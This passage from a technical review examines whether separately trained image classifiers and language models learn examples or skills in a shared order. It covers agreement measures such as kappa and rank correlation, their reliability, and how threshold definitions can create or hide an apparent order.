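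*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) gives a real example, although it measures how much models improve on each problem, not when they improve. It compares eight independent training runs, by different groups, that started from the same small mathematics model. On the 249 problems in the main analysis, which the starting model rarely solved, 36% of the variation in one run's gains was shared with other runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of eight runs therefore has a reliability of 0.82. Duan got almost the same figure by splitting the runs into halves and comparing their averages.

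High reliability also makes disagreement more informative. Duan compared the average gains for this starting model with those for another and found a rank correlation of 0.25. Both averages were reliable enough that the correlation would have been about 0.8 if the underlying gains had been the same. Noise can't explain the gap, so the two starting models improved on different problems.

### A shared order in image classifiers

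Hacohen and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that separately trained networks learn in the same order. They began with a measure of agreement for each image. If N networks have each trained for e epochs, then

agreement on an image = (number of networks that classify it correctly) / N

They compared the distribution of this share over all images with a null model, which gives the distribution expected if the networks had the same accuracy as the real ones but each got images right independently of the others. Suppose 27 such networks are each right on half of the images. The share of correct networks will then be near 0.5 for most images, and 23 or more networks will give the same result, right or wrong, on fewer than 1 image in 3,000. If the networks instead learned the images in exactly the same order, the share would be 1 for half of the images and 0 for the other half.

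The real distributions looked much more like the second case. Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After a few epochs, for most images, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong. As training continued, images moved from the peak near 0 to the peak near 1, with few in between at any time. The same happened with other image collections and with 100 networks that assigned programming-language tags to questions from the website Stack Overflow. When the researchers split Fashion-MNIST into 60 parts of 1,000 images, networks trained on different parts still learned the same test images in a similar order.

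To compare whole collections of networks, Hacohen and colleagues correlated the images' accessibility scores (mean correctness averaged over runs).

| First collection | Second collection | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-50 | 13 other ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| 27 ResNet-50 | 6 DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 27 ResNet-50 | 22 AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| 100 small VGG | 19 VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
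| 100 small VGG | 20 VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |

All of these correlations compare averages over networks, so they don't show how well two single networks agree. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.99 for averages of 13 implies a reliability of about 0.88 for a score based on one network per point in training (between 0.83 and 0.94, allowing for rounding). That is still high, but according to the appendix, the researchers trained new networks from scratch for each of seven points in training, so such a score combines seven different networks. The score for one network followed through all seven points could be noisier, because the same network's quirks would affect every result.

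The averages are more useful for comparing architectures. They contain little noise, so the agreement of 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet probably reflects a real difference. Some of that difference may come from final accuracy, as AlexNet gets 45% of images wrong and ResNet-50 only 24%. Images that AlexNet seldom or never learns all have AlexNet scores near zero, however early ResNet-50 learns them.

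Hacohen and colleagues also combined each collection into one classifier by majority vote. To allow for differences in learning speed, they compared the two classifiers when they had the same accuracy, which amounts to measuring the overlap between the first k images each learned. At an accuracy of 50%, two independent classifiers would both be right on 25% of images, and each would be right alone on another 25%. In the experiment, the number of images that only one classifier got right stayed low and nearly constant as accuracy rose. After the AlexNet classifier levelled off at about 60%, the ResNet-50 classifier learned the remaining images that only AlexNet had got right, then new ones.

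### Cases without a shared order

The same research shows that networks do not always learn examples in a shared order. Hacohen and colleagues created artificial images of small striped blobs, called Gabor patches, in 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. They trained 100 networks on these images and measured the share of networks that classified each image correctly. The distribution of this share across images had a single broad peak that moved slowly towards 1, although a second peak partly appeared for the test images at the end. In another experiment, networks had to separate points from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions that overlapped heavily in each of 3,072 dimensions. The results resembled the null model of independent networks throughout.

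With random labels, there was no shared order either. The researchers measured how two-peaked a distribution is with the score

kurtosis − skewness² − 1

Kurtosis describes how heavy a distribution's tails are, and skewness describes how lopsided it is. The score is 0 for a distribution with only two possible values, 0.8 for a flat one and 2 for a normal one. On pictures of five kinds of small mammal, the score never exceeded 0.22 for networks trained on the correct labels. With shuffled labels, it never fell below 1.07 on training images or 1.35 on test images.

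A shared order might also come from the images alone, if any learning method picks up typical images before unusual ones. To test this, Hacohen and colleagues used AdaBoost, a method that adds simple classifiers one at a time, each concentrating on the examples the earlier ones got wrong. They used up to 100 linear classifiers and treated the number added so far as training time. On CIFAR-10, AdaBoost's learning order had a correlation of 0.35 with the average order of 100 neural networks. When AdaBoost used the internal activations of an ImageNet-trained network instead of raw pixels, the correlation was 0.05.

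Both correlations were highly significant (p ≤ 10⁻²⁰), but with so many images, even a correlation of 0.05 is significant. AdaBoost was much less accurate than the networks on raw pixels, but that can't fully explain the correlation of 0.35, because the correlation fell further when better inputs made AdaBoost far more accurate. More accurate classifiers may also get most images right from the start, leaving little order to compare. The experiment shows that different methods can learn the same images in different orders, but it tested only one alternative to the networks.

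### Chance-corrected agreement

Two networks that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most images whatever they have learned. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use it to measure "error consistency", or whether two classifiers make errors on the same images. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they are independent, the expected share of images that both get right or both get wrong is

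expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and kappa is the part of the remaining agreement that the classifiers achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two networks with 90% accuracy would be expected to agree on 82% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers on 160 line drawings. The highest kappa was 0.793, between a 121-layer DenseNet and an 18-layer ResNet, even though their architectures are quite different.

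Kappa compares networks at one moment, so it measures agreement about which items they have learned so far. If the two accuracies are equal and neither network forgets anything, kappa equals the corrected overlap of the earliest k items. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives another interpretation for equal accuracies. A kappa of 0.7 is what we would see if the second network copied 70% of the first one's results and got the rest right or wrong independently.

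This interpretation doesn't hold when the accuracies differ. Suppose two networks learn images in exactly the same order, but at some step one has learned 80% of them and the other 50%. They agree on 70% of images and the expected agreement is 50%, so kappa is only 0.4. Klein and colleagues point out that kappa is even 0 if one of the classifiers is perfect, regardless of what the other does. Networks that learn at different speeds should therefore be compared at equal accuracy, not at equal numbers of steps. Small test sets also make kappa imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images.

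A high kappa may also come from shared decision biases. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) partly attributes the very high values between image classifiers to such biases. If two networks both overuse the answer "frog", they will both get frogs right and both mistake other animals for frogs, whatever else they have learned. Kappa also does not depend on which wrong answer a network gives. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the measure to language models by using the probability of every answer option, so two models that prefer the same wrong answer count as more alike.

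### Very easy and very hard items

Kappa corrects for accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between items. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, each with one change, such as different starting weights, data order or training algorithm, and also trained a network with a different architecture. Kappa with the original network was around 0.7 in every case, and changing the architecture made hardly more difference than changing the seed.

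They then looked at individual images across 13 of these networks. All 13 classified 48.2% of the images correctly and all 13 got 14.3% wrong, so any two of the networks could differ only on the remaining 37.5%. If the networks had been independent and all images equally hard, all 13 would have been right together on fewer than 1% of images and wrong together on practically none. The pattern was similar for 11 deliberately diverse models, including some trained without labels or on images with captions. "Trivial" images, which at most one model got wrong, made up 46.0%, and "impossible" images, which at most one got right, made up 11.5%.

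These unanimous images can produce a high kappa almost by themselves. Suppose two networks agree on the 62.5% of images that were trivial or impossible for the 13 ResNet-18 variants, and are right or wrong independently on the rest. If both networks have the average accuracy of 69%, kappa would be about 0.57. A reader might conclude from this that the networks are broadly similar, even though their errors on images of intermediate difficulty would be unrelated.

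Meding and colleagues tested this by removing the trivial and impossible images and calculating kappa again. Kappa fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero, and they conclude that the uneven difficulty of the images had masked real differences between models. But removing images on which all networks agree necessarily lowers their average agreement. With three networks, every remaining image is one that either one or two of them get right, so exactly one pair in three agrees, no matter how the networks work. Meding and colleagues reply that two models could still agree on the remaining images, which is true of any one pair but not of all pairs at once. The effect is weaker with 13 networks than with three, but choosing the images with one set of networks and measuring kappa on another would avoid it.

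Rank correlations have the same weakness. Reliability depends on how much learning times differ between items as well as on noise, so adding very easy and very hard items raises it. If the shared variance quadruples and the noise stays the same, a reliability of 0.6 rises to 0.86. The agreement is real, since the networks do learn the easy items before the hard ones, but it is little evidence about the order of the items in between. Mixing very common and very rare items can have the same effect, which researchers can try to remove with partial correlation.

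Uneven difficulty may also explain why networks learn some artificial datasets in a shared order but not others. Meding and colleagues generated images of pure noise in 100 classes that differed only in the standard deviation of their pixels, which was 1 in the first class, 2 in the second and so on up to 100. The first two classes are therefore easy to tell apart, and the last two are nearly identical. Networks trained on these images agreed about as well as they did on photographs. Hacohen and colleagues used two overlapping Gaussian distributions, neither of which was easier than the other, and the networks learned the points in unrelated orders. Natural images therefore aren't necessary for a shared order, and a few groups of items with very different difficulty may be enough.

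## Do different definitions put the same examples first?

Stable-correct time, forgetting events and loss each reduce a trajectory to one number. A researcher ranking examples has to choose one of these measures, but the choice hardly matters if they all give nearly the same ranking. Kwok and colleagues tested whether the rankings agree, using their 40 CIFAR-10 networks. Each was a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, trained for 160 epochs. They scored every training image in every run.

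### Agreement between averages

Their scores included mean loss and mean accuracy over training, stable-correct time, forgetting events, and the size of the network's error early in training. They also used two rankings published in other research. One of these, ensemble agreement, measures how much separately trained models agree about an image.

Kwok and colleagues averaged their scores over the 40 runs and compared all the rankings in pairs. Every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6, and the lowest correlations involved ensemble agreement. They then used principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between images. This component accounted for about 85% of the variation and gave almost equal weight to every score. They interpret it as a common notion of difficulty.

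The 85% depends partly on which scores went into the analysis. If n scores all have the same correlation r with each other, then

share of the first component = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

so ten scores with a correlation of 0.83 would produce a share of 85%. But three copies of one score and a single unrelated score would produce 75%, even though they measure two unrelated things. Mean loss and mean accuracy are not copies, but both come from the same outputs of the same networks, so a high correlation between them is no surprise. The correlations with ensemble agreement are better evidence for a common difficulty because that ranking comes from other models.

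The analysis also covers only images that the networks trained on. Kwok and colleagues suggest that difficulty on held-out images may be a second dimension, which they could not detect with their data. Like prediction depth, an image's difficulty can differ depending on whether the network trained on it.

### The noise in a single ranking

The ranks of individual images are much less certain. From one five-run average to another, the typical image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, but the 95% limits on the movement were 10% to 40%, or 5,000 to 20,000 places. When Kwok and colleagues divided the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the images switched halves between the two sets of runs, compared with the 50% expected from two random divisions.

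These figures also show roughly how noisy single runs are. If scores are normally distributed and r is the correlation between the two averages, then

share of images that change sides = arccos(r) / π

Shares of 5% and 20% correspond to correlations of 0.99 and 0.81. The reliability of one run would then be about 0.94 for the most stable score and 0.46 for the least stable, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

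Li and Ni measured single-run reliability directly with eight seeds, and their results are within this range. Reliability was 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on CIFAR-100 for the size of the network's error early in training, and 0.79 and 0.84 for how much the probability of the right label fluctuated between epochs. With a reliability of 0.55, about 31% of images would be on different sides of the cutoff in two single runs.

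A score with little noise can still give an unstable ranking if the images' scores are close together. Suppose one score spreads 50,000 images evenly from 0 to 100 and has a typical error of 1 point. There are 500 images per point, so the typical error in rank is 500 places. Another score has a typical error of only 0.2 points but spreads the same images evenly from 0 to 5. With 10,000 images per point, its typical error in rank is 2,000 places.

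Real scores are also unevenly spread. If 60% of the images on the first scale scored between 0 and 10, a 1-point error would move an image in that range by about 3,000 places, but an image outside it by about 220. Kwok and colleagues found that their less noisy scores also tended to be more tightly packed, and that every score ranked most images inconsistently.

### Accidents that two scores share

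A single chance lapse during training can raise both an example's count of forgetting events and its stable-correct time. Suppose a network forgets an image at epoch 140 and relearns it at epoch 145. This adds one forgetting event and delays the image's stable-correct time to epoch 145. In another run, the lapse might not happen, and both scores would be lower.

Kwok and colleagues found that an image's forgetting count in one run predicted its stable-correct time in that run better than its average count over all the runs did. The same was true of mean loss and mean accuracy. For most other pairs of scores, the average was the better predictor.

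A score from a single run can predict a second score from that run better than the first score's average over many runs, but only if the errors in the two scores are strongly related. Suppose the two scores measure exactly the same underlying difficulty, and each has a single-run reliability of 0.6. The first score, averaged over very many runs, would have a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77, with the second score from one run. If both scores came from the same run, their correlation would be 0.60 with independent errors and 0.84 with an error correlation of 0.6. In this example, the single run becomes the better predictor once the error correlation exceeds about 0.44.

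In Li and Ni's simulation of scores averaged over two seeds, computing both scores from the same seeds raised the estimated correlation between them by 0.15 when their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and by 0.29 when the error correlation was 0.6. Their corrected correlation of 0.88 for real CIFAR-100 scores avoids this inflation because the two scores came from different seeds. Other estimates from the same four seeds were between 0.89 and 0.98. The two scores therefore share most of their underlying order even when they don't share random variation from the same runs.

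Combining many scores from one run doesn't remove the noise either. Kwok and colleagues used the first principal component of the scores as a score, and it was about as unstable as the average individual score. If the scores' errors had been independent, combining the scores should have cancelled much of the noise. Training more networks therefore stabilises a ranking better than computing more scores from the same networks.

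### When the loss stops being informative

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compares six rankings of CIFAR-10 images. Two use the loss at epoch 10, one from a VGG-11 network and one from a ResNet-18. Two use the stable-correct times of the same architectures, averaged over five seeds. The last two use the c-score, which measures how well networks predict the label of an image that was not in their training data. One uses loss, and the other uses the share of correct predictions.

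All six rankings were highly correlated with each other. The table shows how well VGG-11's loss at epoch 10 agreed with the other five and with the loss at later epochs.

| Ranking compared with VGG-11's loss at epoch 10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 loss, epoch 10 | 0.82 |
| VGG-11 stable-correct time | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18 stable-correct time | 0.63 |
| C-score based on loss | 0.74 |
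| C-score based on correct predictions | 0.81 |
| VGG-11 loss, epoch 60 | 0.72 |
| VGG-11 loss, epoch 200 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-18 loss, epoch 60 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18 loss, epoch 200 | 0.07 |

Some of this agreement comes from how Wu and colleagues calculated stable-correct time. Their algorithm adds an image's average loss over training to the epoch at which the network learned it. This breaks ties between images, but it also makes the time-based rankings depend partly on loss. The c-scores are a more independent check because they measure networks' accuracy on images the networks were not trained on.

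ResNet-18's loss at epoch 200, near the end of training, was the one clear exception. Its correlation with every other ranking was between 0.07 and 0.10, including only 0.10 with ResNet-18's own loss at epoch 60. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised the training images and so had close to zero loss on all of them. A ranking by loss would then depend on tiny differences between images that the network already classified with near certainty. VGG-11's loss was still informative at epoch 200, so the number of epochs alone doesn't determine when this happens. Researchers who rank images by loss should check that the losses still differ appreciably.

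The rankings also depend on ordinary training, in which the network sees all the images throughout. When Wu and colleagues trained one network on the hardest images first and added easier ones later, it learned more of the difficult images early, and the order in which it learned the images correlated much less with the usual order. The difficulty these scores share therefore depends partly on how the network is trained.

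### Differences between architectures

Wu and colleagues measured stable-correct times for 142 combinations of architecture and training method. Convolutional networks learned examples in similar orders, especially when they were the same type of convolutional network. The orders differed more between convolutional and fully connected networks.

To find the individual images behind such differences, Kwok and colleagues tested whether each image's average score differed between two architectures by more than the variation between runs would explain. Switching from ResNet to VGG made more difference than changing the depth of a ResNet. The number of weights in each network explained little of this.

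They then tried to identify a network's architecture from its scores on just eight images. They chose the eight that were most sensitive to architecture, fitted a logistic regression to the scores from 20 runs, and tested it on 20 others. For most types of score, the regression distinguished VGG-16 from ResNet-20 perfectly. It was less accurate with eight random images and no better than guessing with the eight least sensitive ones.

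The result shows that the architectures didn't all learn every image at the same time, apart from random noise, because then no set of images could identify the architecture. They could still share an order. The test used scores instead of ranks, so it might also succeed if one architecture learned everything later but in the same order. The eight images were also chosen from 50,000 for their sensitivity, so they provide little evidence about the rest. A few images could be learned at very different times even with the high correlations that Hacohen and colleagues found between architectures.

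The most sensitive images looked harder than the least sensitive ones. A shared order may therefore be more reliable for easy images, although these also have less room to differ if every network learns them in the first few epochs. Hugging Face's public data release *Precomputed scores from Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* includes scores for CIFAR-100, ImageNet and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Researchers can use it to test whether the pattern extends beyond convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

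### Language models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found strong agreement between two scores for language models. They used direct preference optimization, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to favour one response to a prompt over another. For each pair of responses, the margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred one. It starts at 0, and an example counts as learned at the step after which m always stays above 0.4. The other score is the validation loss, which is the loss on examples left out of the training data:

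loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Gao and colleagues trained four models with two to nine billion weights, ten times each on different subsets of the data, and tested them on 300 held-out examples. The correlation between average learning time and average validation loss was 0.92 or 0.93 for every model.

These scores are closely related by definition. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.51, so the learning time is when the loss on an example falls below 0.51 and stays there, and the other score is that loss after training. If the loss curves have similar shapes, those that cross 0.51 early will also end low. The result supports using validation loss as an easier-to-measure substitute for learning time in this kind of fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence that very different definitions would agree.

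Other definitions agree much less. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs, a token's learning time was almost unrelated to its forgetting score. Setbacks after the halfway point don't change that learning time but would delay a stable-correct time. The scores used for image classifiers may therefore point to a single notion of difficulty partly because they penalise the same lapses. Liu and colleagues' comparison of threshold rules doesn't help here, because it measured agreement between models, not between rules within one model.

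Scores based on training are also only weakly related to simple measures of text difficulty. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, fine-tuned three older language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran each model with ten seeds and tracked 3,647 examples at 12 checkpoints. No training-based score had a correlation above 0.05 in absolute value with sentence length, word rarity or any other text measure. Together, the text measures explained less than 10% of the variation in any training-based score.

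Disagreement between human annotators was a better guide, but still a weak one, with a correlation of −0.30 with the model's average confidence in the right label. The text measures also included perplexity, which is how poorly a pretrained model predicts a sentence. Perplexities from two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, had a correlation of about zero, so those measurements may be unreliable. Sentence length doesn't have this problem because it is easy to measure exactly.

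Difficulty rankings from different language models agree more closely on some problem sets than on others. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from the results of eight reference models. It then split the models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the two groups' rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.82 on the E2H-AMC problem set but only 0.46 on HARP. By the Spearman-Brown formula, rankings from all eight models would have reliabilities of about 0.90 and 0.63.

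Generated answers add another source of noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined a claim that models hardly improve on some mathematics problems during reinforcement learning, even though they occasionally solve them. They trained a model with half a billion weights on 1,023 problems, using five seeds. The model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, at a little over a third of the rate for problems classed as learnable.

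The set of unlearnable problems also depended heavily on how Chakma and colleagues combined the runs. They started with 292 problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. The original rule excluded any problem that went unsolved throughout training in at least one of the five runs, which left 74. Excluding only problems that went unsolved in all five left 228, and using any single run left between 145 and 150. Averaging a numerical score over more runs reduces noise, but combining yes-or-no labels in this way also changes the definition of unlearnable.

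Much of the apparent disagreement between runs came from testing rather than training. Chakma and colleagues tested one checkpoint twice, with 32 answers per problem each time, and compared the two sets of hard problems. Of the problems in either set, 80% were in both. The overlap was 75% for separately trained models, so retesting the same model produced about four fifths as much disagreement. With 8 to 16 answers per problem, the overlap between repeated tests was 63% to 73%, and they estimate that reaching 90% would take 242 answers per problem.

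## Can the choice of definition create or hide a shared order?

The same two networks can appear to learn in similar orders under one definition of learning and in quite different orders under another. Liu and colleagues' study of 91 language-model skills is a useful test case because it reports agreement between the same models under several definitions.

### The implicit curriculum

Liu and colleagues propose that language models acquire skills in a similar order during pretraining and learn to combine skills only after learning the separate parts. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis and test it on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as forming a plural or translating a word, and 38 are composite tasks that chain simple operations. The prompt includes examples of the task, and the researchers score answers by exact match.

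The main comparison covers ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Three are OLMo-2 models, one is OLMo-3, four are Pythia, and two, Amber and Crystal, are from the LLM360 project. The checkpoints come from the first trillion tokens of training, or the first 300 billion for Pythia, whose training ended there.

They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%. With this rule, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, as mentioned earlier, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models generally learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to words, then to translate, with harder and composite tasks last. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in three it came before both.

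The rule makes the result for composite tasks easier to obtain. A composite task that a model never learns also counts as emerging no earlier than its parts, so some of the 54 cases may be tasks the model never learned. The parts can also pass the 80% threshold before the composite task does, even if combining them requires no further learning. For example, if a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time.

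An appendix compares four definitions for nine of the ten models, which form 36 pairs.

| A task counts as learned when accuracy | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Exceeds 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Reaches 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

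Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B have the lowest correlation in both relative rows. Under a fixed threshold of 50%, their correlation is 0.72.

### The case for absolute thresholds

Liu and colleagues attribute the low correlations under the relative rule to weak models. On the paper's 173-question test of English-to-French translation, a model that never does better than 4% reaches half of its best with four correct answers. It might get there at an early checkpoint, even though it can't usefully translate. A strong model that ends at 90% has to reach 45%, which may happen much later. We would then be comparing a few lucky or easy answers in one model with real competence in the other.

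A fixed threshold well above chance avoids this. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model reaches this threshold when it becomes able to carry out the computation, perhaps because it has formed a circuit for the task, which is a group of internal components that perform a computation together. On this view, the models become able to carry out the computations in the same order, and relative thresholds measure something less meaningful.

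Baherwani and colleagues provide some support for the link to circuits. They studied attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when processing the current one. For several small tasks, they copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so a sudden success can reflect a specific internal change. But the timing varied between seeds, so circuits don't guarantee a shared order.

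Another result in the paper does not depend on a threshold. For each task, Liu and colleagues calculated a function vector, which summarises the model's activations when it does the task correctly. They then predicted the accuracy curves of 26 composite tasks from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks for the predictions, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points.

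These predictions suggest that tasks with similar internal representations develop similarly. They don't show that models share an order, because the method predicts each task from other tasks in the same model. Squared correlation is also lenient here, because it is high for two steadily rising curves even if one ends at 30% and the other at 90%. Predicting every task from the average curve of the others would be a useful baseline.

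The correlations for individual pairs fit part of the explanation based on weak models. Their averages within and between two groups of models are below.

| Models compared | Pairs | Accuracy exceeds 50% | Half of own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Amber with each other | 6 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| OLMo and Crystal with each other | 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| One model from each group | 20 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

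Most of the drop is between the groups. The grouping is based on the results, so it probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, if weak models' relative learning times were mostly noise, weak models should agree poorly with each other. But the three Pythia models in the appendix, which include the smallest model in the study, correlate with each other at 0.75 to 0.87. Weaker models may therefore reach their own low maximum early on the same tasks, which would make them agree with each other but not with stronger models.

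Apart from the difference between reaching a level and exceeding it, the absolute and relative thresholds also give identical times for any task on which a model reaches 100%, because half of 100% is 50%. The gap between 0.86 and 0.53 must therefore come from tasks that at least one of the two models did not master.

### A shared order from final accuracy

The fixed threshold also has biases. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, show that a correlation as high as the one it reports can arise without shared learning speeds.

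One reason is that an absolute threshold partly ranks tasks by final accuracy, as in the earlier example of skills X and Y. Suppose every task follows the same kind of curve as X and Y, with final level A and time scale s. The table gives the time to reach three thresholds, in multiples of s.

| Final level A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 50% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
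| Accuracy of 80% | 1.61 | 1.85 | 2.20 | 2.83 | 3.71 |
| 80% of own best | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

A task that levels off at 0.82 takes 2.3 times as long to reach the 80% threshold as one that levels off at 1.00 at the same speed. Suppose each task has the same final level in two models, with the tasks spread evenly over these five values, but the models' speeds on the tasks are unrelated. If the speeds typically vary by a factor of about 1.35, the expected correlation between the models is 0.5 for the logarithms of the absolute-threshold times and 0 for the relative-threshold times.

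The agreement in this example is real because both models end up better at the same tasks. But a researcher who saw only the absolute-threshold times might mistake this similarity in final performance for a similarity in how fast the models learn each task.

### A shared order from tasks that nobody learned

Liu and colleagues give every task that a model never learns the same learning time, just after the end of the period studied. These tasks tie for last place, so any failures that two models share raise the correlation.

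Suppose two models fail on the same 30 of 91 tasks and learn the other 61 in unrelated random orders. The learned tasks occupy ranks 1 to 61, which average 31. The unlearned tasks tie, so each gets the average of ranks 62 to 91, which is 76.5. All 91 ranks average 46. Spearman's rho is the linear correlation of the ranks, so its expected value is the variation the two rankings share divided by the total variation.

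The shared part is the difference between learned and unlearned tasks:

61 × (31 − 46)² + 30 × (76.5 − 46)² = 41,632.5

The rest is the variation among the learned tasks, which on average contributes nothing to the correlation because the orders are unrelated:

61 × (61² − 1) / 12 = 18,910

Expected rho is therefore

41,632.5 / (41,632.5 + 18,910) = 0.69

If u is the share of tasks that both models fail to learn, the general result is approximately 3u/(1 + u + u²).

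| Tasks unlearned in both models | 10% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rho | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The effect is weaker if the models fail on different sets of tasks. If the second model fails on the same 30 tasks and 15 more, the expected rho is 0.54. All of these correlations would be significant in an ordinary test, because its null hypothesis is that the whole ranking is random.

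Liu and colleagues apparently didn't drop unlearned tasks in the appendix, even though the number of tasks varies from 93 to 107 between pairs of models. For any given pair, the number is the same under all four definitions, but it would be lower at 80% than at 50% if they had dropped unlearned tasks, because more tasks would go unlearned at 80%. The number also matches the available data. The paper plots 107 training curves each for OLMo-2 1B and Amber, and the comparison between them has 107 tasks.

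Those numbers are higher than 91, possibly because some results are counted twice. The plots include curves named after whole groups of tasks, such as "coreference" and "logical_ops", as well as curves for the tasks in those groups. If the extra curves are group totals, the items in the correlation are not fully independent.

The paper doesn't report how many tasks each pair of models both failed to learn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It says that accuracy on composite tasks with reversal usually stayed at zero, and 12 of the 38 composite tasks ask for a whole word in reverse. If two models both failed on only those 12, the expected rho across all 91 tasks would be 0.34 even if the models learned the other 79 in unrelated orders. An overall rho of 0.81 would then imply a correlation of about 0.71 among those 79. With 30 shared failures, it would imply a correlation of only 0.39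 among the remaining tasks.

Shared failures could also explain much of the gap between the two kinds of threshold. Under a relative threshold, a model that makes any progress on a task eventually reaches the required fraction of its best performance, so that task isn't tied for last. Suppose the correlation between two models' learning orders is 0.5 under a relative threshold, and also 0.5 under an absolute threshold when only learned tasks are counted. Including 30 tasks that neither model learns would raise the correlation under the absolute threshold to 0.84.

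The effect of raising the threshold from 50% to 80% is evidence against shared failures as the main explanation. The higher threshold leaves more tasks unlearned, which would tend to raise the correlation if the models failed on the same ones. Instead, the average correlation for the 36 pairs fell from 0.86 to about 0.82. But it may have fallen because the stronger models had learned many of the tasks that the weaker ones failed at the higher threshold.

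### A shared order from small tests

Short tests, which tend to cross a threshold early by chance, can also affect the order. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a task is 30%. On a test of ten questions, it exceeds 50% if it gets at least six right, and the probability of that is

P(6) + P(7) + P(8) + P(9) + P(10) = 4.7%

where P(k) is the binomial probability of k correct answers. Over 20 independent checkpoints, the probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.953²⁰, or about 62%. With 179 questions, the number in the test of "run" to "running", it is practically zero.

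Real checkpoints are not independent, because a model often repeats its answers from one checkpoint to the next. If its answers never changed, the probability would stay at 4.7% for any number of checkpoints, so the true probability is likely between 4.7% and the figure for independent checkpoints.

Short tests with two possible answers are more vulnerable to lucky guessing. Three logic tasks in the suite have 12 questions each, with answers such as "True" or "yes". A model that guesses at random scores above 50% on such a task at 39% of checkpoints. It scores above 80% at about 2% of checkpoints, which gives it a 32% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent checkpoints. The 50% threshold is therefore no higher than chance on these tasks, although Liu and colleagues describe their absolute thresholds as above chance for all tasks.

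Luck of this kind can create a shared order even though the lucky checkpoints differ between models, because each test has the same length for every model. A short test will tend to cross the threshold too early in all of them, while a long test will not. If this put every short test ahead of every long one, with two equal groups and random order within each, expected rho would be 0.75. The actual effect would be much smaller, because at 4.7% per independent checkpoint, half of the lucky crossings would take at least 15 checkpoints.

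Simple tasks also tend to have shorter tests. Of the 48 simple tasks in the paper's full list, 37 have 50 questions or fewer, while all 38 composite tasks have at least 165. Lucky crossings would therefore make simple tasks seem to be learned first, as the hypothesis predicts.

The three-checkpoint rule in the appendix partly tests whether brief, lucky crossings of the threshold produced the shared order. If results are independent, a model with a true accuracy of 60% on a ten-question task has a 61% chance of exceeding 80% at least once in 20 checkpoints, but only about a 0.2% chance of doing so three times in a row. If luck had produced most of the shared order, the stricter rule should have weakened it considerably, but the average on the same 36 pairs fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

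That result doesn't rule out luck in the choice of questions. If the ten questions on a short test happen to be unusually easy, every model will pass early and keep passing. A different set of ten might put the task later in every model's order. Unlike requiring a streak, testing with new questions can correct this.

### How a definition can hide a real order

A low correlation can also be misleading. The relative threshold could make two models look very different because of tasks on which one model never answers correctly. Half of a best accuracy of zero is zero, so the rule, taken literally, gives such a task the earliest possible learning time.

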